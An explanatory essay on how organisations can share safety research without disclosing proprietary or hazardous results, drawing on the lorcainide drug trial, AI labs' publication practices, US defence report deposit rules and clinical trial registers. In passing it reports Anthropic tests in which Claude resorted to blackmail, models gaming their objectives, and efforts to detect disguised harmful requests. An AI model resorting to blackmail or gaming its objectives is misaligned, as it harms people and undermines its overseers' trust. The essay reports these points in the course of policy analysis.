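# Sharing safety research between organisations without disclosing proprietary or sensitive results

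## Why safety findings are withheld and what an incomplete record costs

Sharing safety research between organisations means giving results about how a technology can cause harm, or how to prevent that harm, to others who build, test or regulate the same technology. Companies, laboratories and governments have tried many ways of doing this, but they often withhold results because these may be worth money to a rival, useful to an attacker or secret by law. The problem is old in medicine, aviation, chemicals and defence, but recent in artificial intelligence, as are most of the arrangements for dealing with it there.

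The term safety finding covers every such result, including a failed attempt at prevention. Proprietary information is what an organisation keeps secret because rivals could profit from it. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as the method of an attack. Organisations that pool their findings can place reports or data in a repository, which is a central store, or list each project in a central register, with or without its results. Coverage is the share of existing relevant work that the repository or register holds. An organisation with something sensitive to share may redact the document, removing passages before wider release, or de-identify the record, removing whatever shows which organisation or person it came from. It may limit the recipient to covered uses, which are the purposes it permits. Or it may give the material to a trusted intermediary,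 a body that receives confidential material from several parties and passes on only what agreed rules allow. An incident report is a notice sent to an authority when a defined event has occurred, which makes it narrower than a continuing exchange of findings.

A medical trial from 1980 shows how a safety finding can go unpublished for years. The cardiologist John Hampton and colleagues gave 95 heart-attack patients either a placebo or lorcainide, a drug against irregular heart rhythms. Doctors at the time believed that suppressing such rhythms would save lives. The drug did suppress them, but nine of the 48 patients who took it died, compared with one of the 47 on placebo. The team had not set out to measure deaths and attributed the difference to chance. The Lancet and two or three cardiology journals rejected the paper, and the manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons unrelated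 to the trial. Hampton later recalled in an article for the James Lind Library that the team then forgot about it, and the results were not published until 1993.

By then other researchers had found the same danger in a much larger trial. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested encainide and flecainide, two drugs in the same class as lorcainide, on patients who had survived heart attacks. Its investigators stopped that part of the trial after 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo.

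The two experiments match only loosely. The drugs were related but not identical, the earlier team was studying heart rhythms, and Hampton concedes that nobody can know whether lorcainide killed those patients. If the drug had no effect, chance would produce a split that lopsided in about 1.5% of such trials, so the result is only suggestive. But a 1988 review that pooled 14 trials of anti-arrhythmic drugs had put the odds of early death about a third higher with the drugs and fallen just short of statistical significance, so it needed one more trial pointing the same way. AI may already have a small parallel. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI and Anthropic, two frontier developers (companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models), each accidentally let automated graders score a model's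 written reasoning during training.

### Four reasons for keeping a finding back

Nobody in the lorcainide case was trying to keep a secret. In other cases, an organisation may withhold a finding because it has commercial value, because spreading it would be dangerous, because the law forbids disclosure or makes it costly, or because nobody has time to write it up. Several of these reasons can apply at once. Outsiders see only that nothing has been disclosed, so they cannot easily tell whether a laboratory is protecting the public or its sales.

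The 2025 essay *On closed-door AI safety research* tries to separate these reasons in the case of AI, drawing on published testimony and conversations with current and former employees. It expresses high confidence that frontier developers keep some safety research internal, but much lower confidence about why. Its best guess is that most of the unpublished work is explained by mundane causes, such as lack of time and results too incremental to seem worth publishing.

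Besides these mundane causes, the essay suggests that companies may also withhold safety findings for commercial advantage, which it calls safety hoarding. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that AI developers are private companies that gain by beating their competitors, whatever their mission statements promise. A developer known as the only safe one can charge cautious corporate customers more. A technique that stops a model from gaming its objectives also makes the model more useful, so a company that publishes it gives competitors a way to improve their products. If governments tighten the rules, the developer with unpublished methods will comply first. And a company that has found a safeguard too expensive to run may prefer that nobody else learn about it.

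These are conjectures, and one of them is too broad. A commenter on the essay objected that customers will pay for protection against everyday failures but have no reason to pay for a lower chance of global catastrophe, because everyone bears that risk whichever vendor they choose. The objection seems sound, and it implies that companies will guard the methods that make a product reliable more closely than research on catastrophic risk.

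Google DeepMind is the best-documented case of a laboratory restricting publication for commercial reasons. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that it had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. According to the summary of that report in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), the aim was to stop competitors from profiting, and researchers found it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in products or revealed valuable techniques. Former staff also told the newspaper that the company had grown wary of papers that made Gemini, its main model, look worse or less safe than rivals. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research.

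It is harder to judge how much of this affects safety research. The embargo covers strategically sensitive papers in general and delays them rather than blocking them, and DeepMind has since published a long account of its approach to the safety of advanced AI. Still, a finding that a product has a dangerous weakness is almost by definition a safety finding, and it falls within the group that staff described as hard to publish.

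Self-driving cars provide firmer evidence of the commercial motive. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations in 2023 about why companies rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes. The interviewees agreed that sharing would help, and one found it absurd that the autonomous cars around the San Francisco Bay "just collect the same data over and over." Yet none reported using outside safety-critical data to design vehicles. They also gave little weight to the obstacles that earlier research had stressed, such as privacy. Most of their companies already blur faces, and the study concludes that privacy may be little more than an excuse.

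The interviewees worried most about how much a rival could infer from shared recordings. A company's choice of which events to record reveals how it defines danger. One engineer's team, for example, looked for images of a person lying on the ground, since a serious collision with a cyclist tends to leave someone there. The format and labels of the recordings give clues to the sensors and machine-learning models, including prototypes that the company has never released. A collection of failures also shows where the system breaks. Raw recordings are also expensive to make usable. One interviewee described a labelling department of 600 to 700 people, and a company that has paid for such a department will regard the labelled data as its own.

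Twelve interviews can show that a motive exists and how it works, but not how common it is. Sandhaus and colleagues recruited through personal contacts because the companies' secrecy made open recruitment difficult, and they warn that this may have favoured people unusually willing to talk. If so, the industry is more closed than the interviews suggest. Applying the findings to AI is more doubtful. The closed-door essay draws the parallel but also notes that buyers already insist on safe cars and that carmakers must demonstrate safety before deployment, while developers of language models in 2025 faced no comparable test.

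Information hazards are a different and often better reason to withhold findings. If a company's testers find a way past the safeguards of a model already in public use, publishing the method would help attackers. Other safety research is dual-use, meaning that it also helps make models more capable. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, can reveal ways to make the model run better. Another commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* put scalable oversight, which is research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check, in the same group and thought it was a large part of what the laboratories do. A developer that withholds a dual-use method to keep it from careless rivals also keeps the advantage for itself, and outsiders cannot tell which reason decided the matter.

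The law can forbid disclosure, as with classified defence research, or it can expose an organisation to liability for what it discloses. Interviewees in the car study pointed out that many of the rare events in their recordings show drivers breaking the law, which raises the question of who is responsible for a crash. A written finding is also evidence of what a company knew and when. General Motors knew that a faulty ignition switch could cut the engine of a moving car and disable the airbags, but took ten years to recall the 2.5 million vehicles. It paid compensation on 399 claims, including 124 deaths. The closed-door essay cites that case as a precedent but gives no comparable example for AI, and the employees it quotes mention embarrassment rather than liability. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. A commenter recalled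 that the press vilified Claude, Anthropic's model, after the company published tests in which it resorted to blackmail, although in this commenter's view Anthropic was the only company reporting such results openly.

Finally, the time it takes to write up a finding can be enough to keep it private. A lead researcher at Anthropic described colleagues as free to publish but said that teams weigh a result's usefulness against the effort of writing it up. The results left unpublished are often negative. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, posted results that they did not consider a good fit for a paper. They had tested sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many separate features in the hope that each will match a concept a person can recognise. They used them to detect users with harmful intent, including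 users who disguised their requests with tricks absent from the training examples. A simple classifier working directly on the model's internal activity, which needs far less computation, succeeded almost perfectly. A detector built on one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. One built on about twenty features fitted them but did distinctly worse on the new tricks.

That result saved other teams a lot of effort, since much of the field had invested in the same tool. They learned of it because somebody chose to post it informally. A team with less time or a stricter reviewer would have moved on to the next project without sharing the result.

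### How much of the AI work becomes public

Current and former employees of AI companies give conflicting accounts of how much safety research is published. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, who wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work is unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research relevant to existential risk is published, but added that others at the company might have a harder time publishing. Both accounts can be right, because French-Owen was describing mainly practical work close to the product, on matters such as hate speech, self-harm and attempts to hijack a model through its inputs, while Gao was describing research on catastrophe. This is roughly the split one would expect if customers pay for reliability but not for reducing existential risk. The split isn't clean, though, since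 Steven Adler, another former employee, reported pushback on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. At Anthropic, a staff member said in late 2023 that the policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, but that some work still stayed inside the company.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) found that the number of safety papers at the conferences it surveyed rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The public record has grown, but these figures don't measure the share of safety research that gets published. If unpublished work inside companies grew faster, that share fell even as the number of papers rose. The record may also be skewed by topic. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), corporate research concentrates on alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers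 intend) and on testing before release, with less attention to problems such as bias after release. Companies might be withholding work on post-release problems or doing little of it, but the effect is the same for outsiders who rely on published papers.

The closed-door essay lists a study of publication rates over time as future work. Until someone with access to internal records does that study, any figure for the share of AI safety research that is published is a guess.

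### When secrecy or repetition is the better choice

According to the essay, companies should still withhold working attacks on released models and some dual-use results. It also sees a case for briefly holding back an alarming preliminary result, since a false alarm may lead people to discount the next one. It credits a more unusual concern to the researcher Alex Turner, that models trained on papers about misbehaving AI may learn to misbehave. Turner does not think self-censorship would make much difference among trillions of words of training text, so this is a weak reason for secrecy. The case for withholding a working attack is strong, but a company can usually say that a defence failed without explaining how to defeat it.

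Repeating withheld research can still be useful. Researchers outside the companies who repeat it make the findings public, and a second team with a different set-up may discover that the original result does not generalise. The work on sparse autoencoders supports this. Smith and colleagues called their own results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own." They moved away from the method because other projects had also reported disappointing results, on related detection tasks, on removing knowledge from a model and on steering its behaviour. One of these, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found no consistent gain from adding the tool to simpler methods. It shares two authors with the DeepMind team, so the confirmation was less independent than the number of papers suggests.

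However, all of those results were public, and repetition helps only when somebody can compare them. Two companies that privately run the same failed test, each unaware of the other, duplicate the work, and each still has only one weak result. Each small trial of heart drugs was likewise weak evidence until reviewers pooled the results.

A company can employ its own safety researchers and still let them read what others have already tried, which weakens another argument for withholding findings. The argument is that withholding forces a company to hire these researchers because it cannot borrow its rivals' safety work. This may be true, and it may be useful to have researchers who understand what they build and whose salaries are not going into making models more powerful.

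### What an empty search is worth

Suppose that a team has an idea for a safeguard, searches the repository and finds nothing. How likely is it that somebody has already tried the idea? Call the probability before the search p and the coverage c. The search comes back empty in two situations: nobody has done the work, which has probability 1 − p, or somebody has done it and the repository lacks it, which has probability p(1 − c). Together these make 1 − pc. The probability that the work exists, given an empty search, is therefore

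p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

In a hypothetical set of 100 ideas, somebody has already tried 40. A repository with 60% coverage holds 24 of those 40 and lacks 16. A team that searches it for all 100 ideas finds no record of 76, and 16 of those 76, or 21%, have already been tried. At 90% coverage, the repository lacks only four, and the share drops to four in 64, or 6%.

| Coverage | Chance the work exists after an empty search, if it was 40% before | The same, if it was 80% before |
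|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 80% |
| 30% | 32% | 74% |
| 60% | 21% | 62% |
| 90% | 6% | 29% |

*Illustrative figures, calculated from the formula above.*

Confidence that an idea is new grows faster as coverage rises. In the 40% column, the first 30 points of coverage reduce the chance of a repeat by 8 points, the next 30 by 11, and the 30 after that by 15. A repository needs about 92% coverage to bring the chance below 5%. The number of repeats it prevents rises steadily with coverage, so a half-full repository is still worth having, but the lack of a record in it can't be treated as evidence that an idea is new. In a crowded field, where an idea has an 80% chance of being taken already, even 90% coverage leaves a risk of more than one in four.

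The formula also makes real repositories look better than they are, because it assumes that a searcher finds everything in them. If a repository holds 90% of the work but a typical search finds only two thirds of that, the effective coverage is 60%.

Evidence from AI suggests that organisations are less likely to deposit failures than successes, contrary to a second assumption that the two are equally likely to be deposited. Suppose organisations make 80 attempts at a safeguard, of which 20 succeed and 60 fail, and they deposit 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures. The repository then holds 18 of each, so a reader who counts them would conclude that the approach works half the time, when the true rate is 25%. These numbers are also illustrative, but in general the odds of success in the record equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the success deposit rate to the failure deposit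 rate. Here the true odds are one to three and the ratio is three, so the recorded odds are even.

A bigger repository is therefore not necessarily more accurate. If organisations halved both deposit rates, the record would still show 50%. If they deposited 30% of all results, successes included, it would show the correct 25% from only 24 entries. Readers could correct the bias if they knew the ratio between the two deposit rates, but to work it out they would have to count the missing failures.

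The two problems also make each other worse. In the same example, 44 attempts are missing from the repository, and 42 of them failed. So a team that repeats one of the missing attempts will nearly always be repeating a failure.

### Why others' deposits are worth more than one's own

An incomplete record harms every organisation, but the benefit of adding a finding goes to those who read it. The depositing organisation already knows the finding, so it learns nothing from its own deposit. It also pays for the writing and legal review, and risks a rival gaining from the result.

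Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five companies each have one finding. A company that deposits its finding loses 3, and each of the other four gains 1. If all five deposit, each gains 4, loses 3 and comes out 1 ahead. If one company withholds while the other four deposit, it gains 4 and loses nothing, while the others each gain 3, lose 3 and end at zero. Each company does better by withholding whatever the rest do, but if they all withhold, they all end at zero. Economists call this the free-rider problem. The car engineers agreed that pooled data would benefit everyone, but they were mostly unwilling to release their own.

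Partial coverage makes matters worse, because the first companies to deposit findings bear the full burden of doing so while the repository still has too few entries for anyone to draw conclusions from what is missing.

A company that publishes gets some of the benefit itself. It earns a reputation, and outsiders may catch its mistakes. Because an accident at one company can damage the whole industry, each also has an interest in the others' safety. Publication also attracts staff. Nolan cites figures from the data company Zeki showing that DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires Zeki counted across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% by 2025–26. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. Current and former staff also blamed better-paid offers elsewhere, the appeal of shares in competitors about to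 go public, and low morale, so it is unclear how much the rules contributed. These benefits help explain why companies publish as much as they do, but they come mainly from publishing impressive results. A company gains little from publishing a failed attempt, even if doing so would have saved a rival six months.

If the rules let only depositors read the repository, a company gets nothing by withholding and comes out 1 ahead by depositing. Someone must then check that the deposits are real, because an empty report would give the same access. Rivals in voluntary agreements, such as the one behind the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for exchanging safety information, face the same temptation to benefit without contributing. An authority with power over all five companies can require them to deposit, as the US defence department does for finished research reports.

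## Compulsory deposit of finished reports in US defence research

The US Department of Defense can require researchers to deposit their reports because it pays for the research. A military laboratory, company or university that spends the department's research money must send a written report to its central repository, the Defense Technical Information Center (DTIC). George C. Marshall, then Secretary of Defense, founded DTIC's predecessor in 1951. In its *Policy Memoranda*, DTIC quotes a 1957 report that called recorded conclusions "the end product" of all the research the department sponsors. DTIC collects every kind of military research, not only safety findings, but its long history makes it a good place to check whether compulsory deposit fills a repository.

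### Who owes a report and what goes into it

The duty to deposit reports comes from an internal order and a contract clause. The order, Department of Defense Instruction 3200.12, *DoD Scientific and Technical Information Program (STIP)* (2013), requires the head of every military department and defence agency to send the Defense Technical Information Center (DTIC) "all results, regardless of outcome" of research that the Department of Defense sponsors in whole or in part. The material must cover negative as well as positive results, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the method. A citation alone is not enough. Under the accompanying manual, *Principles and Operational Parameters of the DoD Scientific and Technical Information Program* (2014), a project is incomplete until its results have been documented and distributed.

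The clause *Final Scientific or Technical Report* (2019), in the department's procurement rules (DFARS), extends the duty to outside organisations. A contractor who signs it must send DTIC the approved final report, "not a summary". Organisations that post a report on their own website must still send it to DTIC, according to DTIC's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Since December 2018 the duty has also covered journal articles that the department funds, as DTIC announced in *Public Access Requirements Incorporated into the DoD STIP* (2019).

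Defense Department offices must also search finished and current research before they start or continue a project, so gaps in the repository can mislead them.

The duty covers basic research, applied research and advanced technology development, along with the department's studies and analyses. It deliberately excludes the products of the intelligence agencies, signals intelligence and work on securing communications. According to the Department of Defense manual, DTIC accepts technical memorandums and interim reports but not drafts, inter-office memos, status reports or trip reports. So if a team drops an idea after two weeks and records the failure only in an inter-office memo, DTIC will not hold a record of it unless somebody writes it up in a form it accepts. Summaries of projects that contractors choose for themselves go into a separate database that other companies cannot read.

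A deposit requirement attached to research funding applies only to the work that the funding pays for. Frontier developers pay for much of their own safety research, so a government that wanted those reports would need a law, or a condition attached to something else it buys from them.

The instruction's enforcement provisions look weak. They make a senior research official responsible for monitoring compliance but set no penalty for an office that deposits no reports.

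### Who may read a deposited report

Suppose a contractor tests a new battery for military vehicles and finds that it can catch fire when punctured. The final report goes to DTIC with a distribution statement, a letter code that specifies who may receive it. If the report is classified, it also carries a security classification, which limits it to people with the right clearance and a need to know. DTIC accepts reports only up to the level of Secret, so the repository holds no Top Secret reports. The distribution statement on a classified report stays in force after declassification until somebody changes it.

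Under the Department of Defense's *Distribution Statements on DoD Technical Information* (2023), the office that sponsored the work chooses the letter of the distribution statement and must give a reason from a fixed list. Each reason can be used only with certain letters. The two reasons that matter most for safety findings are "proprietary business information", which protects a company's trade secrets, designs and product research, and "vulnerability information", which protects knowledge of weaknesses in critical infrastructure, including weapons.

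| Statement | Who may receive the report without further approval | Available for proprietary information? | Available for vulnerability information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Anyone | No | No |
| B | US government agencies | Yes | Yes |
| C | US government agencies and their contractors | No | Yes |
| D | The defence department and its contractors | No | Yes |
| E | The defence department only | Yes | Yes |

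*Distribution statements for research reports and two of the reasons for restricting them.*

A sixth letter, F, means that every request for the report goes back to the sponsoring office. The department forbids its use on research reports to keep information moving internally. DTIC treats a report that arrives with no letter as E, so neither contractors nor any other government agency can get it, even if the omission was an oversight.

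Oddly, the table can restrict proprietary information more tightly than a weakness in a weapon. An office may share such a weakness with contractors who need to know about it for their work, but if the report on the burning battery contains the manufacturer's proprietary design, the office must choose B or E, and no other battery maker can read it without special permission. The same two letters apply to test results whose disclosure would give the manufacturer an unfair advantage or disadvantage. Government engineers can therefore compare failures across companies, but the companies can't, even though they are the most likely to repeat the mistake.

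Where possible, the office should have the sensitive parts written as a removable annex, so that the main report can go to a wider audience. For the battery, the puncture tests might go in the main text and the cell chemistry in the annex. This only works if the finding makes sense without the annex, and a finding about a design fault often won't.

Readers outside the department must also register with DTIC, and an official must certify that they have a legitimate business relationship with the department and that the information falls within its scope. Export-controlled reports require a further certificate.

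### Showing that a report exists without showing the text

Readers who are not permitted to open the battery report can often still learn that it exists. DTIC catalogues each deposit from a standard cover form, which lists the title, sponsor, contract number and other details. The contract clause makes the form compulsory, but DTIC tells contributors that it is "strongly encouraged", presumably because it would prefer a report without the form to no report at all.

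A report and its catalogue entry can have different levels of secrecy. The Department of Defense asks authors to write titles, abstracts and keywords for the widest audience the rules allow, and to keep them unclassified when practical. A cover form from the 1980s already had separate boxes for the classification of the report and the abstract, so a secret report could carry an open description. A registered reader might then find an entry for "puncture tests of vehicle batteries" that names the sponsor, but be unable to open the report.

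That is much more useful than a search that returns nothing, because the reader learns that somebody has done the work and whom to ask, though perhaps not how it turned out. The department's information analysis centres gather research on particular subjects, and an entry in one of their collections can direct the reader to the centre that runs it. A specialist at CSIAC, the centre for cybersecurity and information systems, finds out why the reader could not open the document and explains how to proceed.

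Even a report's title can reveal sensitive information. From an entry for tests of a particular attack, an enemy learns that the department takes the attack seriously. Authors can use vaguer titles, but this makes reports harder to find, and the most secret work has no entry.

To request a restricted report, the reader fills in a form. In the 2010 version, DTIC's *Request for Release of Limited Document*, the reader identified the report and explained in detail why they needed it. A contractor also had to name its government sponsor and the official monitoring its contract. DTIC passed the request to the agency controlling the report, which approved it or gave a reason for refusing. When it replied, the agency could also open the report to a wider audience than the person asking. Proprietary data from the department's small-business research programme had extra protection and could not leave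 the government for at least five years without the company's written permission.

Under the instructions on the form, agencies were supposed to answer within 15 days. By 2016, according to DTIC's *Forms FAQs*, they had 180 days, after which DTIC cancelled an unanswered request and the reader had to start again. An agency could therefore refuse a request without giving a reason, by not answering it. The manuals and weapons documents that may still carry statement F may now go to any part of the department if the controlling office does not answer a request within 30 days. The 2016 procedure gave contractors waiting for a research report no comparable right.

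Access may have changed since. In *How can I request DTIC documents?*, an advice page for users of the Los Alamos laboratory's library, Sarah Hayes (2024) told readers to email the Defense Technical Information Center (DTIC), whose staff would send a scan or explain why they could not.

### Why deposits fell between 1967 and 1977

The best evidence on what actually reached DTIC comes from a short study by Thomas Lahr, an intern there, titled *A Study on Decreased Technical Reporting in the Department of Defense* (1981). Annual deposits had fallen by 44%, from about 50,000 reports in 1967 to about 28,000 in 1977. Lahr feared that the collection no longer reflected the most recent or significant research, and telephoned 25 of the department's own laboratories and research organisations to ask why deposits had fallen.

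All 25 produced research reports and sent some to DTIC, ranging from 18 to 1,000 a year. Twelve reported a decrease in formal reports, four a slight decrease, six a small increase in the previous couple of years, and three no change. Lahr then asked the twelve why their output had decreased and printed each answer.

The most common explanation, given in six of the twelve answers, was that results were being reported informally, in memos, progress reports, drafts, briefings or conference talks. The David W. Taylor naval research centre found technical notes and memos cheaper and quicker. The Naval Civil Engineering Laboratory said its engineers had cut their paperwork by writing progress and preliminary reports, often in a form that could not go to DTIC. At the Air Force Avionics Laboratory, some people did not want the "hassle" of editing and publication. Most of the 25 did not deposit their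 notes and memos, saying these were preliminary, internal or of no interest to others. Other laboratories would therefore not find these records of the research.

Contractors were the second source of missing reports. They did between 40% and 90% of each organisation's research, and their share was shrinking at only one organisation. Relatively few of the people Lahr spoke to had any control over contractors' reports, because a separate contracts office was responsible for making sure that DTIC received a copy. The Naval Underwater Systems Center did not know whether its contractors' reports reached DTIC. The Army's Natick laboratories called this one of their biggest difficulties and had started a programme to track the reports more closely. A deposit requirement has little effect if the official who can withhold payment doesn't know about it, and one respondent suggested making contracting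 officials more aware of the requirement.

The answer from the Air Force Human Resources Laboratory is the most troubling for safety research because its staff had been able to obtain a waiver when a report was poor or the results were "not acceptable for publication and dissemination". The laboratory did not explain what made results unacceptable. If failed experiments were more likely to qualify, the waiver would have biased the repository towards successes. The regulations had since changed, and the laboratory now had to publish.

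Few of Lahr's respondents mentioned fear of disclosure. DTIC sorted reports into broad subject fields, and two people thought contractors could use these to obtain restricted reports they had no right to. This made organisations hesitate to send such reports. One of the two wanted narrower fields, and the other wanted the contract monitor to approve each request. Two people also objected to a proposal to declassify the report database, which they thought might reduce deposits further. Respondents spoke much more about time, money and paperwork. This fits the best guess in *On closed-door AI safety research* that most unpublished AI safety work stays inside companies for mundane reasons, although military laboratories have no shareholders, so their reasons may not apply to companies.

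Funding cuts may explain more of the fall than the telephone answers suggest. Lahr cites a study by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which found that basic-research funds for the department's laboratories fell 41% between 1966 and 1975 after inflation. If the rest of the department's research had shrunk as much, the number of reports per dollar would have dropped by only about 5%. The comparison is crude because basic research was only part of the total and the years do not quite match. Even so, a repository's annual intake can fall by nearly half while people deposit the same share of their reports. Nobody counted the reports that should have arrived, so we cannot tell from the fall from 50,000 to 28,000 how coverage changed.

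The survey could not settle the matter. Lahr picked the organisations from directories and on the advice of DTIC staff, and used the questions mainly to get people talking. Those who answered mostly ran report offices and libraries, so they were describing researchers' motives at second hand. They were also speaking to the repository that wanted their reports, which may have made them less frank about secrecy. Surveying anyone outside government required special approval, so Lahr spoke to no contractors, although they did much of the research. The study is good evidence of how reports go missing, but it does not measure how many did.

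Some organisations had already begun to respond. One was linking formal publication to merit pay. Another had made formal reports optional for its scientists, but now required a written justification for each one skipped. Lahr did not check later whether either measure worked.

### What later evidence shows about compliance

GAO came closer to measuring non-compliance twenty years later, but in a civilian system. The National Technical Information Service (NTIS), part of the Commerce Department, collects unclassified research and sells it to the public. By law, every federal department must send it the results of federally funded research that are fit for release. For *Information Management* (2001), GAO decided that auditing every major department was impractical, so it counted the reports that NTIS staff had found on agencies' websites after the agencies failed to send them in. They found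 more than 1,100 in 2000 alone, some of them from the Commerce Department itself. The true number of missing reports was probably higher, because staff could find only those that had been posted online.

GAO then asked officials at the seven agencies with the most missing reports why the reports were missing. Some did not know about the law that bound them. Others saw no point in paying to reformat and transfer a report that was already free online, or believed that their reports were not scientific or technical. None of these reasons involves secrecy, which is unsurprising because the law covers only releasable material.

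The audit also leaves it unclear how much anyone learns from deposited reports. GAO estimated that 81% of NTIS's roughly 2.5 million reports were not readily available from any of the other sources it searched, so the repository was the practical place to look for most of them. But since 1995, NTIS had sold copies of only about 8% of its reports. Sales are a poor measure of use, particularly when newer reports were often free elsewhere, and one report that prevents an accident could justify keeping many that nobody opens.

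There seems to be no equivalent audit of DTIC. GAO has since examined its database of contractors' own projects, but that is separate from the deposit of finished reports. DTIC has long known of gaps. Slides from 2010 show it offering organisations an analysis of their holdings, including the number of reports for each year, and asking authors for journal articles it lacked. It also set up a *DoD Lab Liaison Program* to help laboratories submit documents, particularly restricted and classified ones. An analysis of this kind can reveal a sudden drop in a laboratory's deposits, but not whether the laboratory has stopped depositing reports or stopped doing research.

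The rules have hardly changed since. The May 2026 edition of the procurement rules still contains the December 2019 clause, and in July 2026 DTIC still listed the 2013 instruction and the 2014 manual as in force. In 2026 DTIC advertised close to a million records on its public site. That figure excludes restricted material, and in 2016 DTIC reported that more than half of its research records were available through its access-controlled site. DTIC publishes neither a recent annual count of deposits nor a compliance rate, so outsiders cannot measure its coverage.

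The department could probably estimate how often each laboratory and contractor deposits its reports. The 2014 manual requires the department's offices to enter each research project in a central register when work begins, with an expected end date, and to update the entry at least once a year. The department could then compare the projects that should have ended with the reports it received. If it has ever done this, it has not made the result public.

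## Registers that list projects instead of results

An organisation that refuses to share a report may still be willing to disclose that the work exists. Its register entry can list the study's subject, a contact and an expected completion date without revealing the results. The organisation can then decide how much to share in response to each request.

If a register had listed the lorcainide trial, even without its results, the reviewers whose 1988 analysis needed one more trial might have found it and asked Hampton's team how many patients had died.

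If people register their projects before they know the results, readers can also count the missing results. In the earlier example of a repository with 18 successes and 18 failures, a register of all 80 attempts would show that 44 results were missing, so the true success rate could be anything from 22.5% (18 in 80) to 77.5% (62 in 80). That range is wide, but it would at least stop readers from trusting the apparent 50%. A reader could then contact a random half of the 44 teams. If all 22 replied, about 21 would report a failure and one a success, which suggests that about two of the 44 missing attempts succeeded. With the 18 known successes, that makes 20 in 80, the correct 25%.

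### Contractors' own research for the US military

The US defence department has a register for research that it helps pay for but does not commission. Defence contractors choose these projects themselves, usually hoping to sell the department something later, and recover part of the cost as overhead on their government contracts. The department reimburses about $4–5 billion a year this way. DTIC, which also runs the repository of finished reports, maintains the register.

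According to GAO's *Defense Science and Technology* (2020), the department reimburses a contractor's research costs only if the contractor has entered the project in the register, kept the entry up to date and marked it complete at the end. Auditors testing these costs first look for each project in the register. The registration requirement applies to contractors that charged more than $11 million of such research to the relevant contracts in the previous year, and the department encourages smaller ones to register too. A senior official said submissions rose from under 1,000 a year to between 5,000 and 7,000 after the department made summaries compulsory.

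GAO examined the entries for a random sample of 444 projects completed between 2014 and 2018 and found that some descriptions were much more detailed than others. Many entries gave the project's estimated cost as $1, and GAO decided not to use any of the cost figures. Its reviewers also tried to separate low-risk improvements to existing technology from riskier attempts at something new, but 19% of the entries contained too little information to tell. That share fell from 31% for projects completed in 2014 to 14% for those completed in 2018, so the entries may have been improving, though each year's sample included only about 90 projects.

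Contractors told GAO that they had to be careful what they wrote because the register is unclassified and a full description might disclose classified or proprietary information. Yet rivals cannot read the entries, because only defence department staff who work on research or acquisition can search them. If companies write vaguely for a customer that reimburses them, they will probably write even more vaguely for competitors. Because of the restriction, two contractors can also duplicate each other's work without knowing it, unless an official happens to read both entries.

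Few officials searched the register. Excluding DTIC's own searches, the Air Force made more than 55% of all searches in 2019, mostly from its research laboratory. Staff there used the entries to choose which projects to hear about at meetings with contractors, a sensible use of a register that contains little about results. But GAO found no sign that the department or the military services had considered contractors' projects in four recent science and technology strategies. A 1999 instruction had required the department to consider this research in its planning. The 2014 version dropped the requirement, and a senior official could not give GAO specific reasons for the change.

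The number of entries is also a poor guide to how much research the register covers. Completed projects fell by a third between 2014 and 2018, from 3,403 to 2,242, while reimbursements grew by about 12% a year. Projects may have become larger, or contractors may have put more work under each entry. A 2016 rule gave them a reason to do so, because they had to discuss each project with a defence official before starting it. The department withdrew the rule in 2018 after companies complained about the burden.

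GAO recommended that the department review contractors' projects every year when planning its own research, and that DTIC consider asking for more information, including final costs and the type of innovation. The department agreed to both. DTIC proposed changes to the fields, a senior research official endorsed them in June 2021, and GAO closed that recommendation as implemented. The recommendation for an annual review was still open in July 2023, when officials expected to issue a revised instruction by December, 18 months later than first planned. The department had therefore agreed to collect better information before requiring anyone to review it. Some contractors had told GAO that they doubted planners would use additional information but suspected auditors would.

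### How trial registers expose missing results

Medical journals got researchers to register their studies, without funding them, by making registration a condition of publication. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors introduced this rule in 2005, and its member journals expect researchers to register a trial before they enrol the first patient, when nobody knows the result. Researchers who might want to publish a success therefore have to register the failures too. The rule also covers studies that don't involve drugs, because the editors define a trial as any project that assigns people to groups in advance to study cause and effect. *A Protocol for a Feasibility and Acceptability Study*, the plan for a project to improve the oral health of low-income Chinese Americans, cites this definition.

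A company that never intends to publish in those journals can ignore their rule. The US Congress went further in 2007 by passing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act, which the FDA enforces. The organisation responsible for a covered trial, called the sponsor, must enter it on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. It must then submit summary results within a year of the last patient's final visit for the trial's main outcome. The regulations that clarified which trials the law covers did not take effect until January 2017.

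The register held more than 500,000 studies in July 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. Most are exempt from the law, including observational studies, tests of behavioural treatments and phase 1 drug trials. Exempting phase 1 trials leaves a serious gap for anyone interested in safety, because they are usually the first to test whether people can tolerate a drug.

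The law also allows some commercial secrecy. A sponsor testing a product, or a new use of a product, that the FDA has not yet approved can apply to delay reporting its results by up to two more years. Rivals can see that the trial exists, what it tests and when it should end, but they have to wait for the results.

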